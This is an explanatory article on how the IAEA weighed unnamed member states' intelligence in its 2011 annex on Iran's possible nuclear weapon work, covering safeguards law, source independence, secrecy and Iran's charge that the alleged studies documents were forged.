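# How the IAEA used member states' intelligence in its 2011 report on Iran's possible nuclear weapon work

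## Background: Iran, the Agency and the first intelligence files, 2002 to 2011

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), based in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 8 November 2011 its Director General issued a report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (IAEA, 2011), with a fourteen-page annex on what the Agency calls the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. The annex set out information, in twelve areas, that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Henderson, 2011), published the same day, remarked that earlier reports had dealt with such concerns in a few sentences.

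Much of the information in the annex came from the intelligence services of the Agency's Member States, which the annex does not name, and the Agency could only partly check it. Iran called the central documents forgeries. The Agency gave its final judgement in December 2015, and more evidence emerged after that. If states ever create an international body to verify agreements on AI, it might well depend on national intelligence in the same way.

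### What a safeguards agreement lets inspectors see

Under the IAEA Statute, a 35-state Board of Governors oversees the Agency and appoints its Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership. The Director General heads the Secretariat, the staff who write the Agency's reports and may not take instructions from any government. If inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must then report the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency itself can only cut off technical assistance and suspend a state's membership rights, and the Security Council decides on any stronger penalties.

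A country's safeguards agreement determines what inspectors may do there. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), and Iran's agreement entered into force in May 1974. Under it, Iran declares its nuclear material, reports each change in the inventory and provides design information on its facilities. Inspectors take measurements and samples, apply seals, and compare what they find with the declaration.

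Much lies outside the audit, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) explains some of the limits. A plant that produces heavy water does not count as a nuclear facility, so Iran had no duty to declare the one it was building at Arak. Nor did it have to declare a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran that had made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Agency asked to see the workshop anyway, citing Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran refused at first, then let inspectors into part of the workshop in March 2003 and all of it in May.

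Weapon design is even harder for the Agency to detect. Engineers can calculate how a bomb's core would behave, fire detonators or redesign the inside of a missile's nose without using any uranium. This work leaves no discrepancy in the nuclear material accounts and no uranium particles for inspectors to collect on swabs. In the annex, the Agency noted that even a test explosion could leave a site free of nuclear contamination if experimenters used a substitute material or a closed chamber.

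Lawyers also disagree about how far the Agency may search for things a state has not declared. Laura Rockwood, a longtime Agency lawyer, holds that safeguards agreements themselves oblige it to verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she cites the drafting of the model agreement in 1970–71, when negotiators rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material the state had reported, and a series of Board decisions between 1991 and 1993. The opposite view appears in a statement to the Board reproduced in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013). According to that statement, the Board had demanded completeness only for the first inventories of two countries, over Brazil's reservations both times, and any further duty would need a new legal instrument.

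Even on Rockwood's reading, the basic agreement gives inspectors few tools for the job. The main one is a special inspection, a formal demand for access beyond routine inspections, which can include places the state has not declared. An Additional Protocol, which states accept separately, gives wider and more regular access. Iran applied one provisionally from December 2003 until February 2006. On the weapon questions, the Agency could also invoke the Security Council, which in 2010 reaffirmed Iran's duty to give the Agency access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for.

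### How states came to pass intelligence to the Agency

Rights of access are of little use to inspectors who do not know where to go. Under Article VIII of the Statute, each member "should make available" information that it judges helpful to the Agency. This is weaker than the next paragraph's requirement that members "shall" share scientific results that come from the Agency's assistance. Governments can therefore choose what intelligence to share, if any.

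Until 1991, member states gave the Agency little or no intelligence. Fischer, in a 1997 history of the Agency, explains that governments feared exposing their sources or revealing how much their satellites could see. They changed their minds after the Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq to enrich uranium and build a weapon. The programme had apparently begun in 1981, and the Agency had been inspecting Iraq's declared reactors twice a year. Those routine inspections had done their job, which was to check the material Iraq had declared, and the secret programme used none of it. The United States told the inspectors where to look for the hidden plants.

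In July 1991 Hans Blix, then Director General, argued to the Board that the Agency could be fairly sure of finding clandestine work only if it received information on suspect sites, had the right to visit them at short notice, and could count on the Security Council's support. The information would include what states collected by satellite and other "national technical means". The Board later approved proposals for getting the Agency more information, including the results of national intelligence operations.

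The first test was North Korea, which declared in May 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Agency analysts who examined samples of the plutonium and the waste concluded that there had been several operations. Blix told the Security Council, in a briefing published as IAEA (1993), that the two sets of samples were like "two gloves which don't match". Satellite photographs then suggested where the missing waste might be. Two Agency officials who visited a building near the reprocessing plant in September 1992 had seen a single storey with military equipment in it. Photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with the layout of a waste store. At another location, somebody had covered an apparent waste site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

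The Secretariat showed the pictures to the Board in closed session in February 1993. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalls that intelligence agencies then controlled such imagery and that the Board had never before seen a presentation of this kind about one state. The Board endorsed Blix's demand for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

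The episode was, as Fischer says, a "useful precedent" for access to national intelligence. The Agency's own laboratory work had already exposed the discrepancy, so the case did not rest on the photographs alone. Blix told the Security Council only that the information came from "a third party"; Fischer names the United States as the supplier of the images.

Ten years later the Agency had reason to be warier of intelligence. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, writes in his memoir *The Age of Deception* that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq his inspectors followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that there was no evidence of a revived weapon programme. Some Western officials criticised him sharply, but, as Rockwood notes, the Agency turned out to be right.

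### Iran from 2002 to 2011

The Iranian case began in August 2002, when media reports described a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about them in September and visited in February 2003. Iran showed him a nearly finished pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and a much larger one under construction there. Iran also admitted that in 1991 it had imported about 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium, in three chemical forms, without telling the Agency.

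IAEA inspections in 2003 exposed undeclared nuclear work in Iran. Iran maintained that it had developed its centrifuges without ever putting uranium into them, and blamed leaking valves for 1.9 kilograms of missing uranium gas. In August inspectors took samples at the Kalaye workshop and found particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stock. Iran attributed the particles to contamination on imported parts. But in October it admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with the missing gas, run a laser enrichment programme and separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), described an 18-year-old centrifuge programme and a "policy of concealment", but said there was no evidence to date linking the undeclared work to a nuclear weapons programme. By the end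 of 2004 the Agency had confirmed undeclared experiments dating back to the late 1970s or early 1980s.

In 2005 a Member State told the Agency about documents that pointed to a weapon. The alleged studies documents, as the Agency came to call them, ran to over a thousand pages and covered uranium conversion, explosives testing and a new missile payload. Iran rejects them as forged. Iran had meanwhile acknowledged contacts with the clandestine supply network associated with the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The papers it received from the network included fifteen pages that dealt with, among other things, making enriched uranium metal hemispheres. Iran said it had not asked for them. In February 2006 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, which adopted six resolutions over the next four years.

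In August 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed on a work plan for settling the open questions. Within six months the Agency treated six of them as closed or no longer outstanding, which left the alleged studies and some related matters. The Agency showed Iran part of the documentation on the alleged studies in early 2008, and Iran responded in May with a 117-page assessment. According to the Agency, Iran did not engage substantively on the subject from August 2008.

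Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. In 2008, under ElBaradei, the Agency had told the Board that, apart from the fifteen pages, it had no information on Iran actually designing or making the nuclear parts of a weapon, or on related physics studies. The annex to Amano's 2011 report contained allegations about both. The Agency wrote that additional information from Member States and its own efforts had allowed it to refine its analysis. It had informed Iran of this material in October 2010. We can't tell from these dates whether ElBaradei would have published the same annex with the same information.

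In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, offered to receive questions once the Agency had declared the work plan fully implemented. Amano replied that the Agency could not make that declaration. In September he told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the Agency's concerns in more detail, and the annex followed eight weeks later.

### The parts of an implosion device

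Most of the technical allegations concern parts of an implosion device. In such a weapon, conventional explosives squeeze a metal core, in this case made of highly enriched uranium, until it can sustain a rapidly growing chain reaction.

Detonators set off the explosive, and they have to act fast and almost at the same instant. Each one starts a blast wave that spreads outwards from a point, so the initiation system reshapes the blast to close in on the core evenly from all sides. To test a design, engineers can fire the explosives around a core of some other dense metal, such as tungsten. The Agency calls these tests hydrodynamic experiments because the metal flows like a fluid under such force. A test chamber is a vessel strong enough to contain the explosion. The neutron source is a small capsule at the centre of the core. When the implosion compresses it, it gives off a burst of neutrons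 that starts the chain reaction.

The payload is the whole package a missile would carry. It has to survive launch and flight and fit inside the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that comes back down through the atmosphere. A separate firing system makes it explode above the target or on impact.

Much of the development work on these parts needs no uranium, and some of it has uses in conventional weapons or reactor physics, so finding one such item in a country's laboratories proves little. The annex's argument depended on the claim that in Iran these items were connected.

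### The AMAD Plan and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

That claim rests on an account of how Iran organised the work, and Member States supplied most of it. The account starts with the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran confirms that it set up the centre in 1989, but says it was for defence against nuclear attacks and accidents and that this work stopped in 1998. Iran cleared the site completely in late 2003 and early 2004, and said it did so to return the land to the municipality.

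According to the Member States, the centre's activities had become part of a programme called the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Its executive officer was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and an "Orchid Office", perhaps named after a street in Tehran, handled its affairs. Most of the work appears to date from 2002 and 2003, and the Agency learned most of what it knew about the content of the work from the alleged studies documents. The Member States also said that senior Iranian officials ordered a halt in late 2003 because they were concerned about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Staff stayed on to write up their results, and Iran then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces.

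Fakhrizadeh links this programme to the allegations about later years. Member States told the Agency that some of the activities resumed and that he kept the leading role, first in a new section under the Ministry of Defence and from mid-2008 as head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. According to a single Member State, by February 2011 he had moved to an adjacent site and was running the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials as SPND. The Agency believed that it had a good understanding of Iran's activities up to the end of 2003, but acknowledged in the 2011 annex that it had less information about the years after that.

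## How the 2011 annex weighed information and protected its sources

The annex doesn't name the governments that supplied information for its account of the AMAD Plan, so readers had to rely on the Agency's judgement of that information. The Agency explained its judgement in five paragraphs headed "Credibility of Information", before the twelve areas of allegation.

### The evidence the Agency listed

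The IAEA started with the alleged studies documents, a collection of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. It noted that the contents were technically complex and interconnected, and that they showed research, development and testing over time. The collection also included the kind of routine correspondence that a formal programme produces day to day. The Agency met several times with the Member State that had supplied the documents, to ask about the forensic tests that state had run on them and to learn more about the underlying sources. The annex doesn't give the answers or mention any forensic tests by the Agency itself, so readers can't tell how satisfied the Agency was with what it heard.

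More than ten Member States had supplied other information, including procurement records, financial records, details of foreign travel by people said to have taken part, papers on health and safety arrangements, and documents on how to make certain high explosive components. The Agency said this material "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the alleged studies documents. It also covered activities "substantially beyond" them, which weakens the support for some allegations. Papers from before 2005 can't corroborate a claim about 2008, so such a claim depends on whatever the newer suppliers provided.

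The Agency also used information its own staff had gathered by searching published papers, studying satellite images, carrying out inspections and recording what Iran told them. Staff had also talked to several people involved in relevant activities in Iran and, in 2007, to a leading figure in the clandestine supply network. The Agency found these people's accounts consistent with the states' information in time frames and technical content. A supplier of designs is a good source on what the network sold to Iran, but not necessarily on what Iranian engineers did with it years later.

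The last kind of evidence was Iran's own response. Iran had confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the documents, but the Agency found many of its other answers vague, incomplete, late or contradictory. These answers had tended to increase the Agency's concerns, as had the clearing of Lavisan-Shian and Iran's habit of admitting to undeclared facilities only after the fact.

Iran objected to this use of its answers in an explanatory note of 18 November 2011, which the Agency circulated as *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012). Iran complained that when it honestly confirmed the name and address of its Ministry of Defence, the Director General took this as acknowledging forged documents. The complaint has some force, since a competent forgery would also contain a real name. Iran's record of concealment is better evidence, because the Agency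 had established much of it through its own inspections from 2003. But that record shows only that Iran was willing to hide nuclear work, and doesn't confirm any particular claim about detonators or warheads.

### What "overall, credible" claims

In the final paragraph, the Agency found the information to be "overall, credible". It wrote that the information came from "a wide variety of independent sources" and was consistent overall in technical content, the individuals and organisations involved, and time frames. The Agency also based its finding on what it knew about the history of Iran's programme.

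The annex has one clear example of the technical test. A Member State reported that Iran had fired a hemispherical explosive charge in 2003. According to the alleged studies documents, the missile engineers had received dimensions for their new payload that matched those of the charge. A mismatch would have counted against the Member State's information, the documents, or both. The other two tests similarly check whether the same people appear in posts that fit their work, and whether a purchase or journey happened when the alleged programme could have used it.

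Tests like these are good at catching honest confusion and careless invention, but weaker against a supplier who already knows what the new material has to match. In February 2008 the Secretariat briefed Member States on its analysis of the payload, so from then on any of them could have known much of what new material would have to match. A match in material supplied after the briefing is therefore weaker evidence than the same match in material supplied before it. This doesn't show that anybody tailored evidence to fit, and Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the Agency who has doubts about the material, concedes that there is no proof of fabrication (Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*).

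The Agency judged the information to be "overall" "credible", and both words limit that judgment. "Overall" refers to the body of information, so the Agency could have been right about the whole and wrong about several items in it. "Credible" is weaker than "authentic" or "proved". As Iran pointed out in its note, the Agency had reported in 2009 that it couldn't confirm the authenticity of the alleged studies documents, and it didn't claim in the annex to have confirmed it since. It made a stronger claim only about the missile papers, which it thought unlikely to be forgeries.

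The Agency also did not grade the items individually. Its wording gives a rough sense of its confidence, ranging from "strong indications" about the work of a foreign expert to "may have planned" about preparations for a nuclear test. But it didn't define these terms, so a reader who accepts the general verdict still can't tell exactly how confident the Agency was in any single allegation. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the Agency again used all the safeguards-relevant information available to it for its concluding judgement.

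### How to read the attributions

Because the annex gives no names or ratings, the short phrases that introduce each claim are the best guide to its support. The most common, "a Member State", means that one government delivered the information and that the Agency cited no second government for the same point. The phrase doesn't identify the government or show whether it is the same one in different parts of the annex, so readers can't count how many of the allegations came from any one supplier.

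The IAEA sometimes indicated that several claims came from the same state. In the part on explosives, it attributed three claims to "the same Member State": that Iran had access to a particular design for setting off a charge over its whole surface, that Iran used the design in a large experiment in 2003, and that such experiments took place in the region of Marivan. Because these claims shared a source, all of them could be wrong if that state was mistaken or misled.

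When the annex cites "a different Member State", that state is often not corroborating the first one's claim. In the part on the neutron source, one state reported that Iran had worked on making small capsules, and a different state reported that Iran may have tested such components. Each claim therefore came from only one state. In the part on nuclear test preparations, one state reported that Iran had tried out its detonator firing equipment over long distances. The annex identifies the same state as the supplier of the alleged studies documents, which include a paper on the logistics of a nuclear test. A different state told the Agency that the arrangements in the paper directly reflected those used in real nuclear tests. This is an expert opinion about what the paper describes, and the second state could be right about it without knowing anything about who wrote the paper.

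For a few items, the Agency added that it "has been able to examine" the information "directly". It used the phrase for experiments on recovering uranium from fluoride compounds and for some of the information on bomb components simulated in tungsten. The phrase matters because governments share intelligence in different ways. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked in the Secretariat in the years after 2003, described the routine in an assessment for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* quotes. A state usually gives documents or files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, but it may instead hold a closed briefing in its embassy. Direct examination suggests that Agency staff saw the material themselves instead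 of hearing somebody describe it, but not that they authenticated it or could keep a copy. Where the phrase is missing, readers don't know which kind of access the Agency had.

The annex gives neither the name nor the number of suppliers for one important claim. In 2008 the Agency couldn't show Iran that the uranium conversion project and the missile project in the alleged studies documents were connected. It wrote that it later "was shown documents" that established a connection.

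The Agency also marked some points that it had checked itself, which were usually narrower than the allegations beside them. It confirmed that the design for setting off an explosive charge existed and which country it came from, but this leaves open whether Iran ever used it. It confirmed through three routes, including the expert himself, that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. His presence made the states' account of his work there more plausible, but he had another ostensible reason to be in Iran, which was producing very small diamonds with explosives. The Agency brought in experts from states that had not supplied the information to assess what the missile payload might be. This was a sensible way to keep suppliers from judging their own evidence, though the experts could only say what the documents described if they were true.

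### Whether the sources were independent

The Agency's verdict depends heavily on whether its sources were independent, because agreement among several sources is strong evidence only if each learned the facts separately.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst sees a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain explosives test took place. Two governments then report that it did. The analyst judges each report to be five times as likely if the test happened as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, one such report multiplies the odds by 5.

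If the two governments learned of the test separately, the analyst multiplies twice:

1/4 × 5 × 5 = 25/4

Odds of 25 to 4 correspond to a probability of about 86%. But perhaps both governments heard the story from the same defector. Then the second report adds nothing to the first, and the analyst should multiply only once:

1/4 × 5 = 5/4

That gives a probability of about 56%, not much better than a coin toss. In an intermediate case, where the second government had questioned the defector itself and found him convincing, its report might double the odds, which would bring the probability to about 71%. The number of governments matters much less than the number of separate origins. The probability would stay at 56% even if ten governments repeated one defector's story, but three separate origins would raise it to about 97%.

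An outsider reading the annex can't tell which of these calculations to make. The phrases give the number of governments that gave the Agency information, but intelligence services pass reports to one another or recruit from the same circles of exiles. Finding a shared origin requires tracing each report to the person, intercept or document behind it, which suppliers want to keep hidden. Even the Agency may not always have known whether reports shared a source. It wrote that it had asked the supplier of the alleged studies documents about underlying sources, but it didn't mention asking the other states.

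Some of the Agency's sources were certainly separate from the states' intelligence, including Iran's own statements, inspection results and commercial satellite pictures. These mostly confirmed surrounding facts, such as that an organisation existed or that a building had been constructed. They gave less confirmation of what people did inside the building.

It can be hard to judge whether sources are independent, as with the large explosives chamber that Member States said Iran had installed at the Parchin military complex. The Agency wrote that it had confirmed the chamber's dimensions from "independent evidence", including a publication by the foreign expert. *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Kelley, 2015) discusses a drawing of the chamber published in the press and reportedly based on an eyewitness account. Kelley writes that the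 witness's dimensions matched those in the expert's book almost to the centimetre, and he suspects coaching. If he is right, the witness's dimensions don't independently confirm the book's. An honest witness might also have given similar figures if Iran had built the chamber to the expert's design, although few people could judge the size of such an object that closely by eye. Kelley doesn't show that Member States' information came from this witness, but the Agency's wording doesn't rule it out.

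### The case for secrecy

Governments may keep even strong evidence secret to protect their sources. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" (Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*). A state that has discovered a violation would often like others to know about it, but publishing the proof may show the violator, and everybody else, how the state found out. In one of their examples, from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany's release of drone photographs allowed Serbian leaders to return to the mass graves and destroy the evidence. But if a state leaves out the sensitive details, few others will believe its accusation, because states have motives to lie about their rivals.

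Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can offer states an alternative to publishing their intelligence or keeping it secret. The organisation receives the intelligence in confidence, its experts check it against other information, and it publishes conclusions without the details that would expose a source. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed procedures of this kind. The United States, which had been reluctant to share classified evidence, then gave the tribunal intelligence that helped indict Slobodan Milošević and others. The 2011 annex handles intelligence in much the same way.

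Carnegie and Carson's *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) uses new data on intelligence disclosures to the Agency and an analysis of all known proliferation cases. It finds that when the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This is the best evidence that confidentiality brings in information the Agency would otherwise lack. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the Agency's reforms came after the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, both of which gave governments other reasons to cooperate with inspectors and some countries other reasons to give up nuclear work. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment likewise concludes that intelligence sharing is critical to effective verification, while acknowledging risks for both the intelligence services and the organisations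 involved (Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*).

Even with good procedures for handling secret information, each government still decides what to hand over. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson expect states to inform on rivals and to protect themselves and their friends. The organisation usually won't know what a state has held back. So even if every item that reached the Agency about Iran was true, the selection could have been one-sided. A government that held a report suggesting an innocent purpose for some piece of equipment had no duty to pass it on.

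The model also depends on trust in the people who check the information. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an organisation can earn this trust through technical expertise and a record of confirming claims from several sources and rejecting faulty ones. The Agency had such a record from Iraq in 2003. The annex adds little to it, since the Agency didn't say whether it had rejected any information about Iran.

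### Objections to the process

Rauf and Kelley accept that the Agency will receive intelligence. In the passage that Arms Control Law quotes, they object that it has no transparent process for receiving and authenticating this information, and no established way of sharing it with the accused state or the Board. The one exception they know of is the 1993 briefing on North Korea. They also warn that the Agency can't act as a "feedback loop" for intelligence services, which could use its inspections to find out whether their information was right.

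They recommend a procedure modelled on those of the organisations for the chemical weapons ban and the nuclear test ban. The accusing state would give its information to the Director General, who would share it with the Board. The Board would hear the accuser's case and the accused state's defence, then decide what to do, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. Iran had asked for something similar. In March 2013, according to a statement quoted by a reader of the same post, it told the Board that under the chemical weapons model the requesting state, not the Secretariat, bears the responsibility.

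Russia's governor, Grigory Berdennikov, made a broader demand at an Agency symposium in October 2014. Jenkins quotes him as saying that the Secretariat should disclose the origin of any information it uses from outside its own inspections and be ready to defend it in open discussion at the Board. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) reported that Russian diplomats had complained about "intelligence-driven" safeguards for several years. Amano acknowledged that member states were asking "how far we should go" in extending the Agency's methods.

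A public hearing would let the accused state answer the evidence, and an accuser who had to appear in person might take more care. But it would also recreate the dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, because an intelligence service with an agent inside an Iranian laboratory would be unlikely to present his reports to 35 governments and Iran. The Agency would probably lose some of its best information as well as some of its worst. Jenkins, who favours reform, admits that protecting sources while ensuring transparency and due process may not be easy.

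Kelley made a narrower proposal in *IAEA should Investigate Nov 2011 Report on Iran for Forgeries, Lies*, an interview with Steinberg (2012). He wanted the Board to demand an independent, "line by line" review of where the annex's information came from and why, in his view, the Agency had slanted it. He drew on the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he was the Agency's chief analyst on that country. An American analyst with limited experience had insisted that certain aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy refuted him, but their reviews either never reached the decision-makers or did not sway them. American officials also spoke for months about Iraq seeking uranium from Niger before they gave the Agency the supporting documents in February 2003. An Agency analyst showed in about three hours that the documents were forgeries, with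 altered dates, mixed typefaces and the signatures of people who were dead when they supposedly signed.

This is a good argument for letting someone other than the supplier look at the originals, and a small review could do that without the exposure of a public hearing. Reviewers with access to the underlying sources could establish whether two reports shared an origin and publish only the answer. They would still need the suppliers' consent, and governments set very different conditions. According to Kelley, one state told ElBaradei that he could show its material to Iran, while in other cases governments absolutely forbade this. Kelley thinks the Agency should try to verify such information by other means. If it can't, and the supplier won't allow further analysis, the Agency is entitled to reply that it can't use the information.

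The Agency developed some of the information itself, through interviews, literature searches and checks on the foreign expert. Kelley therefore went too far when he told Steinberg that it had developed none and was "parroting" what member states told it. His criticism is stronger for many of the central claims, for which the annex cites only one or more governments.

### Whether the Agency may examine weapon work at all

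Iran also raised an objection that would apply even if every document were genuine. In the note that the IAEA circulated, Iran argued that most of the report dealt with alleged military activities involving no nuclear material, while the sole purpose of safeguards is to verify that nobody diverts such material to weapons. On this reading, a detonator test or a warhead drawing is outside the safeguards agreement, whatever its purpose. Iran added that the IAEA's Statute gives the agency no authority to work with intelligence services and act on what they supply.

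To support the second point, Iran cited a 1995 Board debate on strengthening safeguards, in which some states said that the system should presume innocence and that the Agency should explicitly exclude intelligence data. By Iran's own account, the debate ended in general approval of the measures under discussion. These states foresaw the problem, but their concerns were not a decision of the Board, which had already approved the use of intelligence.

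Kelley agrees with part of Iran's objection. In the interview with Steinberg, he said the Agency had neither the mandate nor the expertise to look at weapons. But he also called it reasonable for a verification agency to ask whether an enrichment plant had a military purpose. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless his main worry is the Agency's expertise.

The IAEA gave its legal basis in the body of the 2011 report, where a footnote cited the Board's repeated confirmation, since as early as 1992, that Article 2 of Iran's agreement both authorises and requires the Agency to check for undeclared nuclear activities. Rockwood defends this reading and others dispute it. It doesn't fully answer Iran, because one can accept that the Agency must look for hidden nuclear activities and still doubt that a test with conventional explosives is one of them. The Agency also wrote that it looks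 for indicators of nuclear-related activities, "including weaponization", in every state with a comprehensive agreement. The reasoning seems to be that a state designing a warhead will need material to put in it, so evidence of the design is a reason to search for the material.

The link between the uranium project and the missile project was very important to this argument. If the documents establishing that link were authentic, the warhead studies were part of a plan that included an undisclosed source of uranium, so the case did involve nuclear material. Iran's note points out that in May 2008 the Agency had acknowledged in writing that it had not given or shown Iran any document linking the projects administratively. The Agency saw the documents connecting them only after that.

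The Agency's strongest argument rested on Security Council resolutions rather than the safeguards agreement. As SIPRI describes in its yearbook, the Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to make the Agency's requirements mandatory for Iran, and the 2010 resolution also covered the weapon questions. The Agency added that its agreement with the United Nations obliges it to cooperate with the Council. Iran replied that the resolutions were unlawful, arguing that the Agency's inspectors had never reported a diversion of nuclear material and that the Council had never determined that Iran's programme threatened the peace. It also insisted that the Council has no power to add to the duties in a safeguards agreement. UN members accept a duty to carry out the Council's decisions, so Iran's refusal was difficult to defend while the resolutions remained in force. But the resolutions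 bound only Iran, and a state not subject to one would have a much better chance of succeeding with the objection about nuclear material.

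## The alleged studies documents and Iran's charge of forgery

The Agency's argument that warhead work fell within its remit depended on a link between a uranium project and a missile project. Its evidence for both projects initially came from the alleged studies documents, and Iran's main answer was that they were forged. The two sides argued about this at length in spring 2008, when the Agency showed Iran some of the documents and asked for an explanation.

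### What Iran saw in 2008

The papers on uranium conversion concerned "green salt", the common name for uranium tetrafluoride. Plants make this solid from uranium dioxide, then convert it into the gas that centrifuges enrich. The missile in the payload papers was the Shahab-3.

The Agency needed permission before it could show Iran the papers. In *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2008) said in March that the Agency had been giving Iran technical information on all the allegations since 2005 and had shown it the green salt papers in 2006. But the Agency could not show Iran the papers on explosives until early February 2008, or those on the missile until mid-February. On 22 February it issued a report complaining that Iran had failed to respond to new information. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, told AFP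 in an interview carried by DefenceTalk that 15 February had been "too late" and that the Agency should have shown Iran the papers two or three years earlier. He was right about the February report, since a week is a short time to study missile drawings. His objection is weaker for the months that followed, because the two sides held a series of meetings on the documents in April and May.

The next report, of 26 May 2008, has an annex listing 18 documents that the Agency had shown Iran. Soltanieh described the sessions to the Board in a statement that Iran Watch published as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). By his account, Iran saw 86 pages from a collection of over a thousand. Iranian experts viewed them as projected slides, took notes and finished in three days. They asked for copies but received only a list, and the Agency told them that the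 United States had not given permission for more.

On 2 June 2008, ElBaradei told the IAEA Board that the Agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran" (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). He suggested that the suppliers release any documents that would not help others to build a weapon, including those said to connect the three subjects. By May 2008 the Agency had seen some of these connecting documents, but it did not hold them, so it could not show them to Iran even as slides. The 2011 annex could easily give readers the impression that the Agency first saw such documents after 2008.

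Iran also argued that the Agency had broken the work plan of August 2007. Under the plan, the Agency would give Iran access to the documentation in its possession, and Iran would review the documents and report its assessment "upon receiving" them all. The Agency could argue that a slide show is a form of access, but Iran could say that it had never received anything, and the words "upon receiving" support its case. After ElBaradei's statement, Cuba asked at an Agency briefing whether the state that supplied the documents had yet allowed the Agency to give Iran copies, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop.

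### The 117-page reply

Iran answered on 14 May with a 117-page presentation on all three subjects, and sent a further reply on 23 May. It first objected to the form of the documents. Most were electronic files, which anyone with a computer can write or alter, and none had a classification mark, although they supposedly recorded one of the state's most sensitive military secrets. Only a few pages were letters, which according to Soltanieh did not follow the defence ministry's official format, and the rest were typed sentences. Iran added that the documents were incomplete and inconsistent in structure. Porter (2009), in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged*, reports that Iranian officials also said the letters lacked government seals and that some of the people named in the documents did not exist.

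Iran also objected to the content. Its officials found technical mistakes in the green salt process, although they could not keep the papers to study them. They saw no reason for the military to design a second way of converting uranium when the civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran already had one and was building a large plant at Esfahan to use it.

In a note of September 2008, which the IAEA circulated as *Сообщение от 28 сентября 2008 года, полученное от Постоянного представительства Исламской Республики* (2008), Iran made a good point about fairness. At meetings that August, the Agency had questioned the form of papers that Iran produced in its own defence on green salt. It asked why a copied first page looked folded and why the typefaces differed, and requested the originals. Iran asked why it had no right to see the originals of the papers that accused it. The need to protect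 a source is a legitimate reason to withhold them, but it still meant that only the Agency could inspect the other side's evidence for signs of tampering.

In the same note, Iran challenged the Agency's remark that the documentation appeared to come from several sources over different periods. Iran replied that the United States had supplied every document on the list except number 18, which the Agency said it had received from another source in 2008. Iran described number 18 as having no Persian in it, only a few English words and three hand-drawn diagrams that the Agency itself had prepared. The Agency's remark could still be correct if the American files originally came from several people. Other states had also supplied information that was not on the list. But if Iran's count is right, the total of 18 documents is a poor guide to how many sources agreed with one another.

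American officials sometimes cited the Agency's judgement to support their own evidence. When Soltanieh repeated the charge of forgery in 2009, an unnamed US official replied that the IAEA itself had accepted the material as credible, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. The United States had supplied most of that material, so the reply gave no reason to believe it beyond whatever reasons the Agency had.

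Iran and the Agency disagreed about what Iran had conceded. ElBaradei said in September 2008 that Iran had acknowledged some of the information as correct, including the names of people and organisations. The Agency's report of that month, IAEA (2008), says that Iran confirmed some of the information but called the documents forged. The Agency also understood Iran to have accepted that some of the activities were real but to have said that they served only conventional purposes. In its note, Iran lists these statements as misquotations and denies doing any of the work described.

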